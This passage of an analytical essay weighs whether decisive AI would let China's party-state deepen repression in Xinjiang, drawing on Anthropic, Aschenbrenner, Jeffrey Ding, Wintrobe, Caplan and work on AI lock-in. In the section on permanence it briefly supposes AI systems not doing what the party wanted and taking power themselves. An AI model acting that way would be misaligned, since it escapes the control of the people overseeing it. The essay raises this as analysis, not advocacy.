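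All of these policies would weaken Anthropic's competitors or enlarge its market. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and others who point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. These interests are a good reason to check Anthropic's reasoning closely, but not to doubt the evidence about Xinjiang, which Anthropic did not gather.

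The reasoning has a gap, because even in the good scenario China gets AI comparable to America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks democracies could use that time to set norms and gain leverage over Beijing. That is possible, but the lead by itself would only delay Beijing's ability to use such AI against Uyghurs by a year or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines millions of robot police, near-perfect lie detection and an army programmed to obey one leader, which would end the risk of coups and revolts. He cites the million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong and mass surveillance as evidence about the party. But he also writes that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", and that anyone with such power would find it hard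 to resist using it. If that is true of anyone, the record in Xinjiang sets China apart less than his list suggests.

His proposed settlement also fits the argument poorly. Once America was clearly winning, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs", which would leave the Uyghurs under the same government. Amodei at least wants a democratic coalition strong enough to limit what autocracies do with AI at home.

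### Jeffrey Ding on speed and determinism

Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding expects AI to need similar adjustments, citing three OpenAI engineers who built software without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". He also thinks China is a slow adopter, because its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

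One reader replied that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve massively in a short time. The criticism is fair, because Ding concedes that AI might differ from electricity if it speeds up its own development but discusses this only briefly.

How quickly China's police have adopted earlier surveillance technology is a better guide to how AI would spread in repression than the history of electricity. The IJOP was flagging people across southern Xinjiang about six months after its app was released, and health codes spread across the country within months in 2020. In both cases the leadership was alarmed and the software was simple. Where leaders were less alarmed, adoption was much closer to the slow pace Ding describes. Well over a decade after the first national camera programmes began, local tracking systems could still lose somebody who crossed a county line. AI would therefore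 probably spread fastest among the police who watch the groups the party fears most.

Ding also accuses Anthropic of technological determinism, the belief that a technology decides political outcomes by itself. He agrees that AI surveillance is worrying but calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that Americans once expected the internet to democratise China, Russia and Iran. It did not, and they see no more reason to expect Chinese networks to make other governments repressive. This is a good argument about countries that have not already chosen repression, but it is much weaker for China, where the party had made that choice and then turned the internet into a source of police data.

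He also rejects the idea that only two futures are possible. He notes that American and Chinese AI are already mixed together. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot.

### Predictions about three different groups of people

The forecast combines predictions about people the party sees as hostile, everyone else in China, and people abroad. Some of these predictions have much stronger evidence than others.

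The record best supports the prediction about groups the party considers separatist or hostile. Beijing has kept the boarding schools and job transfers in Xinjiang through the end of the attacks, the closure of the camps and three changes of regional secretary. In 2026 it wrote assimilation into national law. Anyone who attributes the worst years to terrorism or to Chen Quanguo still has to explain why these policies continued afterwards. With decisive AI, the party would very probably keep trying to turn Uyghurs and Tibetans into Mandarin-speaking, secular and loyal citizens, and would do so more effectively.

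The party-state might not need new camps to suppress Uyghur religious practice. If software could interpret every Uyghur conversation, parents could hardly teach a child to pray without the police finding out, and after a few arrests most would stop. The party could also target other groups, as it did in 1999 when it banned Falun Gong, whose followers were mostly Han.

The evidence is mixed on how the party would treat the wider population. In recent decades it has mostly punished organisers and frightened their supporters, and most of the people whom police traced after the protests of November 2022 received only a warning. But the party has also imposed very intrusive rules on almost everybody when it wanted a social result. Under the one-child policy, which ran from about 1980 to 2015, officials decided how many children most Han couples could have, even though they had no AI and did not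 regard the couples as enemies. Official statistics record about 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone.

The one-child policy also shows how a campaign like this can end. Beijing dropped the limit years after many demographers began asking for a change, once births had fallen so far that it feared a shortage of workers.

The state would most likely know far more about ordinary Han citizens and act on a small part of what it knew. Police might warn a student who was thinking of joining a protest, or a university might quietly refuse to promote a lecturer. Little in the party's conduct since Mao suggests that it would put tens of millions of Han in camps for their opinions. But if the leadership wanted something specific from everyone, such as more births, it could enforce that much more thoroughly than it enforced birth limits in 1983.

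The record in Xinjiang offers little evidence of how the party would treat people abroad, and critics of Amodei are right to distinguish an autocratic government from an aggressive one. They also warn of a "security dilemma", in which each country's defensive weapons look threatening to the other and push both into an arms race. Repression at home is connected to conduct abroad in some ways. The IJOP bulletins included Uyghurs who had become citizens of other countries, and Aschenbrenner writes that police in China have summoned the families of students who attended protests overseas. In *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), Democrats on the US House committee that studies the party say that China exports surveillance tools to dozens of countries. That is a partisan source, and selling cameras to a foreign government is different from ruling its people. Taiwan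 is the important exception, because Beijing regards it as part of China. In 2022 China's ambassador to France said that people in Taiwan would need "re-education" after unification, so if the party took the island, its treatment of groups it considers separatist would become directly relevant. Judging whether it would try to conquer anyone else requires evidence about its foreign policy and armed forces.

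### Removing one limit at a time

Suppose the leadership's aims stay as they were in 2017 and only one of the things that held it back disappears.

If AI had made labour free, the peak number of detainees in Xinjiang might not have been much higher, because the authorities found the guards, police and home visitors they needed anyway. The bigger effect would probably have been to prolong the detentions. Cost was one likely reason the camps closed, and with machines guarding the detainees and doing their old jobs, officials would have had less reason to release them. Free labour would also allow Beijing to extend Xinjiang's system of home visits to the whole country, but so far it has shown no sign of wanting to.

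Perfect information would have cleared the people detained only because officials could not rule out suspicion. But many of the reasons for detention on the Aksu list were true. People had recited the Quran, had a third or fourth child, or travelled to Turkey. As long as officials treated such acts as offences, better data would have confirmed them and uncovered many more.

Fully obedient officials would have changed the number of people detained very little, because refusals like Wang Yongzhi's freed so few. An AI that did exactly what Beijing wanted might even have detained fewer people in some places, because it would not have rounded up drunkards to inflate its figures. The party would gain secrecy, because replacing prison staff with software would leave fewer people who could later emigrate and give interviews.

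The largest uncertainty is whether the leadership would ever order mass killing. Chinese officials received no such order in Xinjiang, and the record gives no reason to think that the leadership wanted to give one, but it cannot rule out a future order. Soldiers and guards might have refused to carry one out, and a robot force would remove that protection.

Foreign pressure seems to have affected the form of repression more than the amount. Detention peaked while journalists and UN experts were already asking questions, and the courts kept imposing long sentences after the camps closed. Without that pressure, the party might have kept the camps open longer or defended them more openly. It might also have let fewer Uyghurs leave China, since it would not have had to bargain with governments such as Kazakhstan's over detainees' relatives.

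Fear of unrest is the hardest limit to assess, because it gives the party a reason to repress people and also a reason to stop. It was one of the main motives for the crackdown in Xinjiang, but elsewhere it has protected people. In December 2022, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of the protests against them. The virus was by then spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering, so the protests were not the only cause, but leaders with nothing to fear from the public could have ignored them.

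### Would a secure party repress less?

If fear of losing power drives repression, a party that could never lose power might repress less. It could afford generous welfare and would have no reason to care what a few dissidents thought. This is a serious possibility, and the economist Ronald Wintrobe's theory of dictatorship helps show when it would happen.

In Wintrobe's model, a dictator's power depends on loyalty, which is fixed in the short run, and on repression, which the dictator can change quickly (*Purge to succeed*, a 1999 review of his book in Times Higher Education). A "tinpot" dictator wants only to stay in office and enjoy it, while a "totalitarian" one wants as much power over people as possible.

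In a much simplified version, power is loyalty plus repression, and a ruler needs 10 units of power to stay in office. With 6 units of loyalty, the tinpot uses 4 units of repression. If an economic boom raises loyalty to 8, the tinpot cuts repression to 2. The totalitarian wants more than 10 units, so he has no reason to cut repression. In Wintrobe's theory he may even repress more, because loyal subjects let him demand more of everyone.

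The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the worst regimes of the last century were totalitarian. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that governments in countries including Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians, and that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. Its main function, he argues, was to turn ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of their rulers, so such a government would stay brutal even when it felt safe.

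Today's party resembles both types, depending on the group it is dealing with. After Mao died, it gave most Chinese people much more freedom over their work and private lives while keeping its monopoly on power, which is roughly how the tinpot behaves. But it has wanted to change the Uyghurs' language, religion and family size, which goes beyond keeping order. If the party were secure, it would no longer need its Xinjiang policy to keep order, but it would still want to change how Uyghurs live.

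The trend under Xi is also discouraging. China was far richer and had a much stronger military in 2017 than in 1997, yet it treated Uyghurs far worse. An optimist could answer that the leaders still felt insecure, since they talked constantly about terrorism and the breakup of Yugoslavia. If so, wealth and military strength were not enough to reassure them, and AI might not be either if they worried about rivals inside the party or about the AI itself.

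Abundance would not necessarily give the party a reason to be kind, either. The party now needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even powerless citizens have some value to it. If AI did most of the work, the party could easily afford to look after everyone, but it would lose much less by mistreating them.

### Cases where the authorities held back

The party-state has sometimes limited its own use of these tools. It punished the Henan officials who turned bank customers' health codes red, and it stopped cities from using social credit scores to penalise residents. In 2025 it introduced national rules on facial recognition.

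China's rules on facial recognition followed public irritation with companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had started to require face scans from season-ticket holders, and a court ordered the park to delete his data. In March 2025 the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules, which took effect on 1 June. Companies may use facial recognition only for a specific and necessary purpose, and they may not make it the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Organisations that store facial data on 100,000 people or more have to register with the authorities.

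These rules give people real protection from hotels, shops and property managers, but much less from the police. Anyone may put face-recognition cameras in public places if they are necessary for public security and marked with a sign. The ministry that runs the police helped write the rules, and no independent body decides what public security requires. Police in Xinjiang could easily argue that it requires a camera outside a mosque.

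In all of these cases the central authorities were restraining local officials or companies, and could have removed the restraint whenever they liked. The cases still suggest that Beijing does not want every possible form of control and dislikes abuses that anger the middle class. Some of this restraint would probably survive decisive AI capability, because leaders would still want orderly administration and might not want every county official to have access to everyone's medical records. But restraint that came from fear of public anger would weaken as the public lost its ability to cause trouble.

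### Why such rule could be harder to end

Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry that a dictatorship with powerful AI could be permanent as well as cruel. Past dictatorships ended, and people who suffered under them could hope to outlive them.

In his Econlib summary (2005), Caplan attributes the short lives of the worst regimes mostly to succession. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's government after less than 13 years. Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors reduced the killing and, in China, began moving towards a market economy. To last, a totalitarian state has to produce heirs who believe in it. Heirs who see freer countries may lose that belief, but a state that isolates them falls behind those countries. Caplan therefore thought the greatest dangers were technologies that solve the problem of succession, and a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

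AI might be such a technology. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly. People forget, change their minds and die, but an AI system can store its goals as digital data, keep many copies and correct any that differ from the rest. If such systems also ran the police, the army and the economy, they could go on pursuing the founder's wishes long after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such institutions could last for millions of years or more if nothing outside disrupted them.

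A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much difference AI would have to make. Suppose four things could end a regime, each with a 0.5 per cent chance a year: a revolt, a coup, defeat by a foreign power, or a decision by its own leaders to change course.

| What could still end the regime | Chance each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2% | 13% | almost never |
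| Foreign defeat or the leaders' own decision | 1% | 37% | almost never |
| Only the leaders' own decision | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Only the leaders' own decision, now ten times rarer | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

Robot police and soldiers could move a regime from the first row to the second, roughly tripling its chance of lasting a century. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but the regime would still be far from permanent. To last a thousand years, it would also have to be safe from other countries and from its own future leaders.

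Aschenbrenner's picture is weakest on future leaders, because a police force that obeys perfectly would also obey a reformer. Deng Xiaoping had to win over or outmanoeuvre colleagues who disliked his reforms, but a successor in command of an obedient AI could open every prison in Xinjiang with one instruction. For this kind of rule to be permanent, today's leader would have to program the system to refuse such an instruction and prevent his successors from changing it. He might hesitate, because a system that nobody can change could also refuse his own instructions. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, which suggests that he wanted to keep his own options open, but doesn't show that he would want to bind his successors.

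This prediction also assumes that AI systems would do what the party wanted. If they did not, the party could lose power to them, which would be unlikely to benefit anyone.

Published estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism are low but not negligible. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, but calls its calculation highly simplified and stresses the uncertainty. The two estimates may be consistent, because 5 per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about half a per cent per century. Caplan might give a different number now, since he made his estimate long before today's AI existed.

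Xinjiang is weak evidence about whether such policies would be permanent, because the campaign has so far lasted about a decade under a single national leader. The years after Mao's death are more informative. The same party, with the same monopoly on power, abandoned many of his policies within a few years because its leaders had changed their minds.
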